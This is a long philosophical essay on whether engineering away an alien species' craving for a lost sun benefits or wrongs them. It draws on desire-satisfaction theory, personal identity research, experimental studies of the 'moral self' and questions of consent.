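Every row assumes that we can add up years and that a point of wanting light is worth the same as a point of wanting dimness.

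The row that ends at 0 also assumes that taking away an unmet want makes someone better off. A strict reader could object that the alien still hasn't got anything it wanted. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, finds it plausible that giving someone a new frustrated desire harms her. If it does, removing one plausibly helps her. But he points out that there is then also some reason to think that giving her a new satisfied desire benefits her.

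The -200 is the least certain figure in the table, because it assumes that an alien can be worse off because of a want it no longer has. Desire theorists disagree about this, as the first section explained. They also disagree about whether a person must know that her desire is satisfied in order to benefit. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* separates this question from the question of when she benefits, and any desire theorist has to answer both. If an alien can be harmed only while it both has a want and believes the want is unmet, the ruined gardens do not harm it and the total returns to 0.

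Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, argues that whether a person's wants are met can affect how well their life goes even if they aren't aware of it. He imagines two businessmen who want love and respect and have no opinion on whether they get them. One is loved and the other isn't, and the first seems to have the better life. This is fairly convincing support for the idea that a frustrated want can make a person's life worse without their noticing. But both men still want to be loved, so the example doesn't support the further idea that frustrating a want someone has abandoned can make their life worse.

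### Parfit's drug

The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's case of an addictive drug. After one injection, you crave another every morning. Neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The craving becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour, but you never run out of the drug, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

You would probably rather not be an addict, and would go on regretting it. But the regret is mild, since carrying the supplies is only a small nuisance, and the morning desire is enormous. If the regret lowers your welfare by 1 point a day and satisfying the craving raises it by 10, then on the total view Parfit has improved your life by 9 points a day. On a preference-affecting view he has made it slightly worse, which is much closer to what most people think.

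A total theorist can reply that the craving is the wrong sort of desire. Dietz mentions that desire theorists can count everything a person would voluntarily choose, or only the things she is genuinely attracted to. On the narrower reading, a joyless compulsion might not count. This may well answer the drug case, but it doesn't answer the case of the dim planet, because the engineer could make the aliens as wholeheartedly fond of dimness as they were of the sun.

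Parfit's own remedy was to stop adding up separate desires and appeal to *global preferences*, which are preferences about one's life, or part of it, as a whole. When you compare life with the drug to life without it, you prefer life without it, however many cravings you would satisfy on the drug.

This works for the drug because the drug doesn't change your view of your life as a whole. You think the addicted life is worse both before and after the injection. The aliens' rewiring can change that overall view too. Before the rewiring, an alien may prefer a life of craving sunlight and keeping faith with the gardens, but a week later it may see that life as a miserable waste. Both views are global preferences, and Parfit's test gives us no way to choose between them.

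### A pill for a man whose life is already good

Richard Arneson's pill is a harder test for the total view than the aliens are, because the aliens have something to escape from, while the man offered the pill is doing well. In Arneson's version, he would give up his marriage, philosophy and mountain biking for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The question is about the switch, but this example makes it easy to object to the new life instead. So Michael St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, has the pill produce a man who happily reads science all day. He stipulates that nobody is deceived about anything and that the new life scores higher on every measure of satisfaction, pleasure and felt meaning.

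Suppose each year of Arneson's life scores +4 now and would score +5 if he took the pill. On the total view, forty years add up to +160 without the pill and +200 with it, so the pill is better for him. This would be true even if he hated the idea, provided the scores already include his hating it.

The political philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of verdict in 1982. He argued that someone who accepts the total view must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and to abandon any loyalty whenever the change promises more satisfaction. Rawls called such people *bare persons*. A bare person may love her husband, but her love gives her no reason to remain someone who loves him. St. Jules asks whether people can really cherish someone they would leave for anything that brought them more wellbeing.

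One could answer that some of us are bare persons and don't mind. St. Jules accepts this. If Arneson cares more about being satisfied than about his wife or his bicycle, the pill suits the values he already has. The objection applies to the man who would refuse, and St. Jules's argument about him seems to me the strongest in this debate. Forcing the pill on him overrides wishes he has, while leaving him alone ignores nobody's wishes, because the desires the pill would have produced never exist.

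The argument is much weaker on the dim planet. If the engineer does nothing, a lover of sunlight suffers for forty years, while no lover of dimness is deprived of anything. St. Jules allows in a note that taking the pill is plausibly better for a person who would suffer much more without it, or who would come to wish he had taken it. So someone can use the same theory to conclude that Arneson should keep his life and that the aliens should lose their craving for light.

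Yu tries to defend the total view without changing how it calculates well-being. He discusses Dorsey's pilot, Faith, who can become an astronaut or take a pill that makes her want to stay a pilot. If both desires are equally strong, the total view makes the two options equally good for her, which seems wrong. Yu answers that the story leaves out some of her desires. A realistic Faith also wants to keep the desires central to who she is, to not have her mind artificially altered, and to lead a meaningful life. The pill frustrates these desires, so becoming an astronaut is better for her.

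This is probably right about Faith, where the two sides start equal, so a small difference decides the matter. The aliens would have to lose 7 points a year from hidden desires to cancel the gain of 280, which is more than the 5 they lose now from missing the sunlight. An engineer who can remove a want for sunlight can presumably also remove a want not to be altered, so on the total view the frustration of that want ends with the operation.

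### Counting only the wants that are already there

Brian Barry, another political philosopher, answered Rawls in 1989. According to Dietz, Barry agreed that a theory which tells us to have as many satisfied desires as possible would turn us into bare persons, but he thought this a poor reading of the desire theory. On Barry's reading, what is good is "for the wants that I actually have to be satisfied". People who hold the person-affecting view about population favour making existing people happy and are neutral about creating new happy people. Barry similarly favours satisfying the desires people actually have and is neutral about creating new desires that will be satisfied. St. Jules cites Barry, Krister Bykvist and Dietz for this idea and defends it, whereas Dietz only sets out the options and finds problems with all of them.

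Christoph Fehige imagines that someone paints a tree beside Sydney Opera House red and then gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that this does her any good. Desires also differ from beliefs in their direction of fit, since a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match a desire. If I think my car is blue, painting it blue is an odd way to avoid having been wrong, and making myself want whatever I am going to get seems odd for the corresponding reason. Connie Rosati makes a related point about people who come to care about new things through hypnosis or brain surgery. She thinks that what they now care about doesn't suit them, and that someone has instead made them suit it.

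On the other hand, it seems good for someone when a friend introduces her to a dish or a hobby that she will come to love, even though she doesn't want it yet. Early death is a bigger difficulty for the view that newly created satisfactions count for nothing. A newborn has no wants about the next seventy years, so on that view it is unclear what she loses by dying, yet she seems to lose nearly everything. Dietz makes the same point about a heartbroken lover who, for the moment, wants nothing from the future.

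Another question is which wants are "already there". Dietz tests the possible answers on a case in which a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. A preference-affecting theorist will say that the hypnosis did her no good. But now that she wants the book, getting it surely benefits her. And if a bystander who knows the hypnotist is coming orders the book in advance, that benefits her too. These three judgements are very hard to reconcile.

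If we count only the wants someone has now, the bystander's order does nothing for her, because she doesn't want the book yet. Saving money that you will want only in old age wouldn't benefit you either. How well a life goes would also depend on when we assess it. The aliens' future enjoyment of dimness would add nothing to how well their lives go if we assessed them the day before the rewiring, but it would if we assessed them the day after.

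Suppose instead that satisfying a desire doesn't benefit someone if the desire has the wrong sort of cause, such as hypnosis. Then the hypnotised woman doesn't benefit from getting her book, even though she now wants it. A rewired alien wouldn't benefit from having a glaring lamp shaded either, which is hard to accept when the alien is asking for shade.

On a third version, called *actualism*, we judge every possible course of someone's life by the desires she actually has. This makes the hypnosis itself worthless in a rather clever way. Judged by the desire she now has, she would have been just as well off if someone had given her the book and never hypnotised her. But in that case she would have owned a book she had no use for. The aliens show how strange this is. The planet would have been equally dim without the rewiring, so if a rewired alien's want for dimness is what counts, it would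 have had everything it wants in a life spent pining for the sun. (This supposes that the want for dimness isn't itself a taste.)

Fehige's own view is *antifrustrationism*, on which frustrated desires make a life worse and satisfied ones never make it better. Creating a desire and then satisfying it therefore leaves someone no better off than before. This fits the book case well, since the hypnosis creates a desire and the gift satisfies it. But on this view the unaltered aliens gain nothing from the living gardens, so they score -5 a year and -200 in all. If the engineer brought the sunlight back with mirrors, they would score 0, the same as an alien who had never been born. Fehige accepts that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than no life, though few others will want to.

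Dietz then constructs the version he thinks comes closest, in which a desire counts from a person's point of view only if its existence doesn't depend on what that person does now. The hypnotist can't claim to benefit the woman by hypnotising her, while the bystander can count her future desire because he has no control over it. All three judgements come out right. But the woman has no control over the hypnosis either. If an engineer rewires the aliens in their sleep, the new satisfactions count for nothing from his point of view but count in full from theirs, so the aliens ought to welcome the operation more than he does. That is an odd result for a view whose appeal lay in respecting what people already want.

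A compromise is to give new satisfactions only partial weight. If the gardens are a commitment, the rewired life scores -200 plus some fraction of 160. At one half, the total is -120 and the rewiring makes no difference; above one half, it helps. St. Jules mentions a mixed view of this general kind but rejects it because he thinks it still imposes too much on people who never asked for the new desires. Partial weighting does avoid the worst results on either side, since Parfit's morning craving counts for less and the newborn's future still counts for something. But I know of no argument for any particular fraction.

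Dorsey instead grants that new satisfied desires raise a person's level of welfare, but denies that this gives her any self-interested reason to acquire them. On his view, such reasons come only from what she wants independently of the choice she faces. He imagines that he has Olympic ambitions that will meet with mixed success, and that a pill would make him content with minimal competence at shuffleboard. He thinks taking it would be a terrible tragedy. Dietz replies that anyone who finds it a tragedy surely also thinks that the pill makes Dorsey *worse off*, a claim Dorsey gave up when he granted that new satisfied desires raise welfare.

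Yu's objection is closer to the aliens' situation. It concerns a man who badly wants to be taller but never can be. If he could come to want exactly the height he has, a lasting frustration would turn into a satisfaction. He plausibly has some self-interested reason to make the change, but on Dorsey's view he has none.

Dietz ends with a consolation for people who share Barry's intuition. Even if the total view is right about welfare, Arneson may have a reason to be true to himself, and other people may have a reason to respect his autonomy. These reasons must be weighed against the welfare at stake, and a large enough gain outweighs them. If Dietz is right, a good part of what people dislike about rewiring is an objection to the process, or a reason of loyalty, which they have mistaken for evidence that the altered being does badly.

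### The case for changing the wants

Some philosophers think that changing people's preferences is a good way to satisfy them. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* starts from preference utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much preference satisfaction as possible. We can do this by changing the world to fit people's preferences or by changing their preferences to fit the world. Zinke calls the version that allows both *liberal preference utilitarianism*.

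Zinke's main example is a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so her preferences can be satisfied only if they change. Her parents should therefore encourage her to paint or take up a sport, or introduce her to punk. Zinke also describes a couple who can afford one honeymoon together. He wants the sea and she wants the mountains, so they can't both be satisfied unless one of them comes to want something else.

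These judgements are sensible, but the parents use gentle methods. They offer the girl new experiences and wait to see what she likes, which is very different from surgery. Zinke could answer that preference utilitarians count only the result, so the method should matter to them only through its effects. That is true, but it is also a reason to doubt that we can learn much about the engineer from the daughter's case.

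Zinke considers the objection that people often have preferences about their preferences. The daughter, for example, may want nobody to interfere with her ambition. Zinke replies that an engineer can change the highest preference first. If he removes her wish for non-interference and then her ambition, no preference remains for the change to violate. This is correct as a count of violated preferences, but it will alarm anyone who thought that such a wish protects the person who has it, since an engineer who changes more of someone's preferences has less to answer for.

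She takes another objection more seriously. It involves a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates a maximally strong one for everything that happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone plugged into the machine intensely wants it to be even. The machine would maximize preference satisfaction for everyone who exists, so liberal preference utilitarians seem obliged to plug everybody in.

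Zinke agrees that this is hard to accept. To illustrate what might be missing, she suggests a rule that we satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only where that is impossible. The rule lets the parents redirect their daughter but keeps the rest of us out of the machine. On the dim planet, it would permit the rewiring only until someone can build mirrors to restore the light. It would not obviously permit the engineer to remove the aliens' loyalty to the gardens, because the aliens can still tend them.

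I think this rule is close to what most people believe. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If only the amount of preference satisfaction matters, there is no reason to put actual preferences first. Any reason to do so seems to come from another value, such as autonomy or being the author of one's own wants.

### One scale for two sets of values

All these sums put the old wants and the new ones on a single scale. The -3 is how a dim year scores by the standards of an alien that loves sunlight, and the +4 is how it scores by the standards of one that loves dimness, so it isn't obvious that we can subtract one from the other.

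Greaves and Lederman describe deep changes of preference within one life as an unsolved problem for the whole preference-based approach. We want to know how well a life goes overall, but the person living it ranks it differently at different times. Relying on their preferences at a single moment seems arbitrary, and Greaves and Lederman find the other proposals that they know of equally unappealing. In their own models, they assume that nobody's preferences change.

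They do examine a method for comparing the welfare of different people, which would also work for one person before and after a change. It relies on *extended preferences*, which rank situations together with the wants one would have in them. An alien might prefer living in the dark and loving dimness to living in the dark and loving sunlight. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that people care a great deal about having the preferences they want to have, and that we should judge their welfare by how far their extended preferences are satisfied. If the alien had the same extended preferences before and after the change, they could serve as the common scale.

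The economist John Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences would agree. He argued that differences in preference have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that people will rank lives in the same way once the description of each life includes those causes. Greaves and Lederman reject this with an example from John Broome. Olga values learning above money, and Neil values money above learning. Even if Olga knew everything that made Neil a happy banker, she would still prefer the life of a happy academic, because her own history still shapes her ranking. The aliens' histories presumably shape their rankings too. A lover of sunlight may think it better to want sunlight and not get it than to be content without it, and its rewired successor may think that absurd.

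If extended preferences differ, we have to combine them somehow, and Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of doing so fails. Suppose Olga would rather be an academic than a banker, and Neil would rather be a banker than an academic. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in a bank than Neil in a bank, and would rather be Neil in a university than Olga in one. Respecting all these preferences gives a circle:

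1. Olga in a university is better off than Olga in a bank, because Olga prefers it.
2. Olga in a bank is better off than Neil in a bank, because everyone agrees.
3. Neil in a bank is better off than Neil in a university, because Neil prefers it.
4. Neil in a university is better off than Olga in a university, because everyone agrees.

So Olga in a university is better off than herself. To break the circle, the theorist must overrule either a unanimous preference or someone's preference about her own life, but the purpose of the theory was to respect people's preferences about their own lives.

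She could add that no rational, fully informed person ever ranks a worse life above a better one. But then, wherever rational people disagree about two lives, neither life can be better. In a country of millions, someone will think education is a curse, and then a life with more education is no better than the same life with less. Or she could insist that fully rational people would all agree. Greaves and Lederman think this is circular in its own way, since preferences are then rational because they match what is better, and things are better because rational preferences match them.

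They suggest two other approaches. One compares where each being's future falls in its own ranking. If each alien ranks the same ten possible futures, and an unaltered alien's future is third from the bottom of its list while a rewired alien's is eighth from the bottom, then the rewired alien is better off. Awkwardly, an engineer could make the aliens nearly indifferent to everything, and they would score as well as the most enthusiastic aliens as long as the order of their lists stayed the same. The other approach takes strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between minds, as we do when we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. That may be right, but nobody has explained in much detail how it would work.

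Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group, and combines their values in a weighted average. Suppose the old alien values the rewired life at -200 and the new alien values it at +160. With equal weights the average is -20, which is better than the -120 of being left alone. The rewiring comes out worse only if the old self gets more than about 78 per cent of the weight. A method like this can be used only once we have a common scale for the two selves' values and have chosen the weights.

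Perhaps the two lives can't be compared on any scale. St. Jules points out that this would not make the rewiring bad. Welfare would give us no reason to rewire the aliens, but also no reason to stop someone else from doing it. It would be surprising, though, if lives lived by different values were never comparable. Greaves and Lederman assume that they are both better off than the average slave in ancient Rome, without first checking whether the slave shared their values. So an alien in agony is probably worse off than a contented one, whatever each wants, even if nobody can say by how much. But scores of -3 and +4 may be too close for us to be that confident.

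When the old and new values favour the same option, we don't need a common scale, so nobody has to work out how many points of sunlight a point of dimness is worth. If the gardens fall to ruin, the two sets of values disagree. By its old wants, the alien does worse rewired, at -200 against -120, but the new alien would hardly choose forty years of craving light. If the engineer removes only the craving for sunlight, and he or the neighbours keep the gardens alive, the rewired life is better by the old wants too.

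## Does the individual survive the change?

All these totals rest on the assumption that the alien who longs for the sun and the alien who enjoys the dark are the same individual. If they are not, the rewiring makes nobody better off, because it ends one alien's life and starts another's in the same body. The +160 then belongs to the second alien.

The argument that a deep change of values amounts to killing has two premises. The first is that a being survives only as long as enough of its mind does, and the second is that the core of that mind is what the being cares about for its own sake. If both are true, an engineer who replaces those values destroys the being, even if its body stays healthy, and puts someone else in its place. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to make room for a happier one.

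### What it takes to survive

The argument concerns *numerical identity*, which means being one and the same thing rather than being very similar. An old man is the same person as the baby he once was, though he is now very unlike that baby. Twins are two people, even if they are almost exactly alike.

On the *biological view*, which Eric Olson and David DeGrazia defend, each of us is an animal and survives as long as that animal lives. The aliens would then survive even if the engineer replaced everything in their minds. Shoemaker and Tobia, in *Personal Identity*, describe the main difficulty. If surgeons swapped your brain with a stranger's, most people would say that your house and debts now belong to whoever has your brain, because that person has your memories and plans.

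That judgement supports the *psychological view*, on which you survive as long as your mind continues. Parfit distinguished two psychological relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having the same desire. It comes in degrees. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was ten, but if she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being ten, the chain still links her to her ten-year-old self.

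Parfit called connectedness strong if at least half as many direct links hold over a day as hold over a normal day in almost anyone's life. Suppose 1,000 links normally survive a night's sleep. A rewired alien wakes with its memories, intelligence, language and friendships, but without two wants and the plans that depended on them. If it loses 100 links, 900 remain, and the engineer would have to cut over 400 more before connectedness would no longer be strong. Loving the sun does seem to matter more than remembering breakfast, but for losing the two wants to be enough, they would have to outweigh everything else in the alien's mind combined.

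Continuity also depends on the speed of change. Replacing an alien's whole mind overnight would break continuity, but replacing a little every day for forty years would not, even if the resulting mind were the same. This is one reason to care about connectedness as well. Because connectedness comes in degrees, a change can be partly like death, which makes a milder version of the replacement argument possible.

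Narrative theories are about who someone is, rather than whether she still exists. Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), holds that a person makes herself who she is by understanding her life as an unfolding story, which has to fit the facts. DeGrazia combines this with the biological view, so that your survival depends on the animal and your story determines who you are. An alien who agreed to the rewiring can tell such a story, in which it loved the sun, the sun failed, and it chose to change. An alien rewired in its sleep remembers decades of work in the gardens and has no idea why it stopped caring. If it decides that it just got bored, its story is false, though it has still survived. So narrative theories, unlike the biological view, give some weight to how the engineer made the change.

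On Schechtman's later view (2014), you survive, roughly, if enough of your biological, psychological and social features continue for other people to go on dealing with you as the same individual. The rewired alien is still its children's parent, and its neighbours still expect it to return the tools it borrowed. None of these theories implies that the dim-planet rewiring kills anyone.

### A smaller stake in the future

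Jeff McMahan developed the milder version in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He imagines that you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, probably happy ones, but you would remember nothing of your past, and your character and values would be radically different. Many people would hesitate to take the treatment, and some would refuse it.

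McMahan explains this with *time-relative interests*. Your present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly your mind now is tied to the mind that will enjoy it. He uses the idea to explain why death seems less bad for a newborn than for a twenty-year-old, even though the newborn loses more years. The newborn has very weak psychological ties to the adult it would become, so its present interest in that future is weak.

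To apply this to the aliens, let *w* be the strength of an alien's ties to its rewired self, where 0 means no ties and 1 means ties as strong as those between a person today and the same person tomorrow. The rewired years are then worth 160 × *w* to the alien now, or 80 if *w* is one half. If *w* is 0, they are worth nothing to the alien now, and the rewiring is no better for it than a painless death.

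But if the engineer leaves the alien alone, its score is -120. (This assumes the unaltered alien's ties to its own future stay at full strength, although forty years would weaken them too.) Even at *w* = 0, rewiring leaves the alien better off by 120. Weak ties can reduce the benefit of the rewiring, but they can't turn it into a harm, because by these scores even death would be an improvement. The replacement argument is a much stronger objection to changing someone whose life is going well. Arneson, who was offered a pill that would raise his total from 160 to 200, should refuse it if *w* is below 0.8.

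The gardens change the result, because a commitment doesn't depend on who will be around to see it fulfilled. If the gardens fall to ruin, the loss stays at 200 however weak the ties are. The rewired future is then worth 160 × *w* - 200, which is better than -120 only if *w* is more than one half.

McMahan's idea is about what the alien has self-interested reasons to want before the change. The later years are no less valuable to the rewired alien who lives them, since it will care about its own happiness as much as anyone does. Nobody knows how to measure *w*, but psychologists have studied which changes people think matter most.

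### What people think a person consists of

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Jim either thinks and acts as before or has lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

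Three of the other experiments used different stories and gave a similar ranking:

| What participants imagined | Participants | Scale | Morality | Memory | Desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery removes one faculty | 148 | 1 (still Jim) to 7 (not Jim) | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| A pill removes one trait | 209 | 0 to 100% changed | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| A soul enters a new body | 318 | 1 to 7, whether the trait goes with it | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
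| A friend has changed over 40 years | 79 | 0 to 100% change to his true self | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 |

In the remaining experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked every moral trait on the list more often than any nonmoral personality trait, including intelligence and creativity.

The scores for single traits are more useful for thinking about the aliens. Participants thought a pill that took away someone's enjoyment of a favourite food would change him by 28 per cent, whereas losing empathy would change him by 64 per cent. The aliens' craving for sunlight is more like the enjoyment of a favourite food. Their devotion to the gardens may be closer to loyalty, which participants expected to survive reincarnation in about 80 per cent of the pairings that included it. If so, an engineer who removed only the craving would leave much more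 of the alien intact than one who removed the devotion. Participants also thought losing the ability to feel pain, the change the Superhappies want to make to humanity, would change a person by 58 per cent, more than losing colour vision or smell.

In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) studied whether people's judgments about identity depend on whether someone changes for the better or for the worse. He began with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848. Gage's friends supposedly found him so much coarser afterwards that they called him "no longer Gage", though historians question the story. Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions, in which a kind Phineas became cruel or a cruel Phineas became kind. They rated whether he was the same person, from 1 (the same) to 7 (someone else). The average was 3.26 when he got worse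 and 2.61 when he got better, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied).

He found much the same with Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. The nobleman fears losing his ideals, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan and asks her to regard him as somebody else if he ever wants to keep the land. Another 140 people read either this story or a reversed one, in which the young man wants to keep the land and the old man wants to give it away. The averages were 3.63 and 2.85. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports a later experiment in which people were more willing to let a brain-surgery patient destroy research data about his former self if he had become kinder (2.77 against 3.80).

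The midpoint of all these scales is 4. Even when a kind man became cruel, the average participant in Tobia's experiments leaned towards saying he was still the same person.

### What the answers can show

The ranking seems solid. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication of Strohminger and Nichols. But a replication doesn't show what participants meant by "the same person". *Nothing Personal* (Starmans and Bloom, 2018) argues that many of these experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. A participant who says that Jim is 70 per cent changed may mean only that Jim is now very different.

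De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) reply in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* that similarity can't explain Tobia's result, because people judge a change from kind to cruel differently from an equally large change from cruel to kind. Starmans and Bloom answered that people see goodness as someone's true self, so a man who becomes good seems to change less. They added that nobody who says "I'm not myself today" means it literally. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* gives a good example in their favor. If the cruel Phineas went to the bank, nobody would refuse to let him withdraw Phineas's money on the grounds that he wasn't Phineas.

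*One—But Not the Same* tests the criticism in two preregistered studies, with plans fixed in advance. The researchers revisited both sets of experiments, but instead of asking whether the changed man was "the same person", they looked at how people used names and pronouns for him. They found no evidence that the kind or direction of change affected whether people thought he was one individual throughout. This is strong evidence that the earlier answers were mostly not about survival.

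People's answers also depend on whether the question is about a specific case or is put in general terms. Shoemaker and Tobia describe experiments by Nichols and Bruno about a hypothetical patient whose thoughts, memories and personality are permanently erased by doctors. About three-quarters of participants said that the patient would still feel pain afterwards. But when the researchers asked in general terms, over 80 per cent denied that a future person could be you without any of your memories.

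Philosophers can't ignore such findings, because their own arguments rely on what people would say about swapped brains. But if changing for the worse ended a person, survival would depend on whose values we used to judge the change. Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked people about Mark, an evangelical Christian who is attracted to men and believes that homosexuality is wrong. Only liberal participants thought that the attraction belonged to his true self. An alien that loves the sun would likewise see the rewiring as corruption, while its successor would see it as a cure. They would then disagree about whether the original alien had died, and they couldn't both be right.

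### Conversions, puberty and changing back

People often change their deepest values, as when a priest loses his faith or a soldier becomes a pacifist, and we don't think they have died. Growing up replaces almost everything a toddler wants, yet we regard the adult as the same person. Starmans and Bloom ask readers whether they have ever known a good person who turned bad, and whether that person then disappeared.

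A defender of the replacement argument can say that a convert's new values grow out of her old ones. She reads, doubts and argues with herself, so her earlier mind produces the later one, whereas the want for dimness that the engineer installs has no such history. This difference is real, but it affects only the alien's wants. Its memories and skills still come from its past in the usual way. Puberty is also a counterexample. Within a few years, teenagers gain powerful new wants from hormones rather than from reasons, and they are still the same individuals afterward.

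The argument is even harder to defend if the engineer regrets what he has done and restores the aliens' old wants after a week. If the rewiring killed them, the restoration killed their successors, and he has killed twice as many aliens as live on the planet. Yet all the aliens are still there, and they love the sun and remember a strange week.

Something can be lost even when nobody dies. Urminsky and Bartels describe how someone with a relative in severe cognitive decline might say both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any contradiction. Similarly, an alien who had spent decades in the gardens with a friend could grieve for the friend's devotion while still living next door to them.

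### Is death a smaller change?

The suicides in the "Normal Ending" of *Three Worlds Collide* test the replacement argument. Akon shares the dead crew members' fear of becoming something else, but he can't understand their choice. "Was being dead a smaller change?" he wonders. He sees death as turning every part of a person into nothing at once.

He is right about the size of the change. A transformed human keeps her body, her memories and most of her relationships. Even someone convinced that the transformation would end her has no reason to choose suicide for the sake of survival, because she expects to be gone either way. In McMahan's terms, if *w* is 0, the transformed life is worth nothing to her now, which makes it no worse than death.

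She needs some other reason to prefer death, and her commitments may give her one. Someone committed to never eating infants can keep that commitment by dying but not by being transformed, because transformed humans will eat infants. Parfit's nobleman similarly wanted to stop his "corrupted later self" from keeping the land. The dim-planet aliens have no such reason to prefer death, because it would stop them from tending gardens just as transformation would.

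The suicides don't show that the transformation kills anyone, because many of those who died may have feared that they *would* survive and eat infants. But that fear can't justify the parents who killed their children. A small child has no lifelong principles to die for, and Akon thinks that the children would not have been so afraid of a world without pain.

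## Is it wrong without consent, even if the result is good?

If an alien survives its rewiring, whether the engineer has wronged it is a separate question from whether he has left it better off. A dentist who breaks into a stranger's bedroom and expertly pulls out her rotten tooth has improved her health, but he has still wronged her by acting without her consent.

### Four routes to the same planet

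To hold the outcome constant, suppose the aliens reach the same state by four different routes. In each case they come to love dimness, stop caring about the gardens and live forty years at +4.

On the first route, an elder argues with the aliens for years until they agree that pining for a lost sun is foolish and that the gardens aren't worth the trouble. Argument alone couldn't change their hardwired wants, so suppose for this comparison that a want fades once an alien thinks badly of it. On the second, the chemical seeps out of the rock. On the third, the engineer explains the operation and the aliens agree to it. On the fourth, he operates while they sleep and never tells them.

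| Route | Did somebody do it? | Did the alien agree? | Did the alien weigh reasons? | Does the alien know how it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | It chose to keep listening | Yes, about the wants themselves | Yes |
| Accident | No | No | No | No |
| Rewiring with consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, about having the operation | Yes |
| Secret rewiring | Yes | No | No | No |

Someone who mourns the loss of the gardens should mourn it just as much when a persuasive elder caused it. The secret rewiring can therefore be worse than the other cases only because of how the change came about. Comparing it with the accident is especially useful because the two differ only in whether somebody made the change.

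### If nobody did it

If Arneson is right that we should be neither glad nor sad when a friend accidentally swallows a pill that changes his desires, then whatever is wrong with secretly giving him the pill must come from the act rather than the result.

"Neither glad nor sad" could mean that the friend's two lives are equally good, or that nobody can rank them. We can test this by supposing that the pill also cures his mild hay fever. If the lives were otherwise equally good, this small benefit should make us glad. If it doesn't, we are treating the lives as impossible to rank, in which case welfare counts neither for nor against the pill.

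The aliens faced forty bad years, so it is harder to feel neutral about them. Most people would probably be relieved to hear that the rock had leaked, though they might be sorry about the gardens.

Suppose the rock hasn't leaked yet, and a passer-by notices the crack and could seal it with cement. Should he seal it? St. Jules raises this kind of question in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* as a challenge to believers in deontological constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would have better results. A constraint that limits only what a person does himself forbids the engineer from changing the aliens' values, but it gives the passer-by no reason to seal the rock, or even to stop a second engineer.

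St. Jules allows that we could add a reason to stop other people. But he also objects that if the rewiring really is better for the alien, an engineer who obeys the constraint withholds a benefit from the being it is supposed to protect. He therefore questions what the constraint is for.

One possible answer comes from medicine, where a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. Doctors who respect her refusal allow the worse outcome, but few people think the rule is pointless. It leaves decisions about her body to her, including the ones she gets wrong. St. Jules also objects that constraints which don't rest on people's welfare or attitudes impose something on them. But a right that its holder can waive imposes very little, because an alien that wants the rewiring can simply consent. And if the aliens have such a right, other people have a reason to defend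 it against a second engineer, just as they would to stop a burglar.

The leak from the rock violates nobody's rights, so the passer-by needs a different reason to seal the crack, and he can get one by asking the aliens what they want. St. Jules appeals to the "Platinum Rule", that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. The passer-by should therefore cement the crack if the aliens would rather keep their devotion to the gardens, and leave it alone if they would rather lose it.

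So respect for what the aliens want can both rule out secretly rewiring them and favour sealing the rock. This concedes a good deal to St. Jules, because much of the objection to the engineer doesn't depend on his avoiding wrongdoing himself. Agent-centred constraints are needed only to explain why most people would still judge an engineer who rewired protesting aliens more harshly than a passer-by who didn't bother to fetch cement.

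### What asking would cost

The engineer could ask the aliens' permission before performing the same operation. If nine in ten agreed, the average gain across all the aliens would be 252 points, compared with 280 if he rewired everyone in secret. The extra 28 points come entirely from aliens that would have refused. So if the aliens can be asked, anyone who defends rewiring them in secret has to defend overriding those refusals.

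An alien that has never loved dimness may not understand what it is agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that change what a person cares about and that she can't properly imagine beforehand. If the rewiring is reversible, an engineer may be able to get round this problem by rewiring a volunteer for a week, changing it back, and asking it about the week. The volunteer remembers the week but judges it by its old values. Its judgement is imperfect evidence, because it may be embarrassed by its recent happiness, as people can be by things they said while drunk. But it still knows far more than an alien that has never been rewired and has to guess.

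Consent given in desperation can still count, as it does when a patient agrees to an amputation because of gangrene. It would be different if the engineer had dimmed the star himself to sell the operation.

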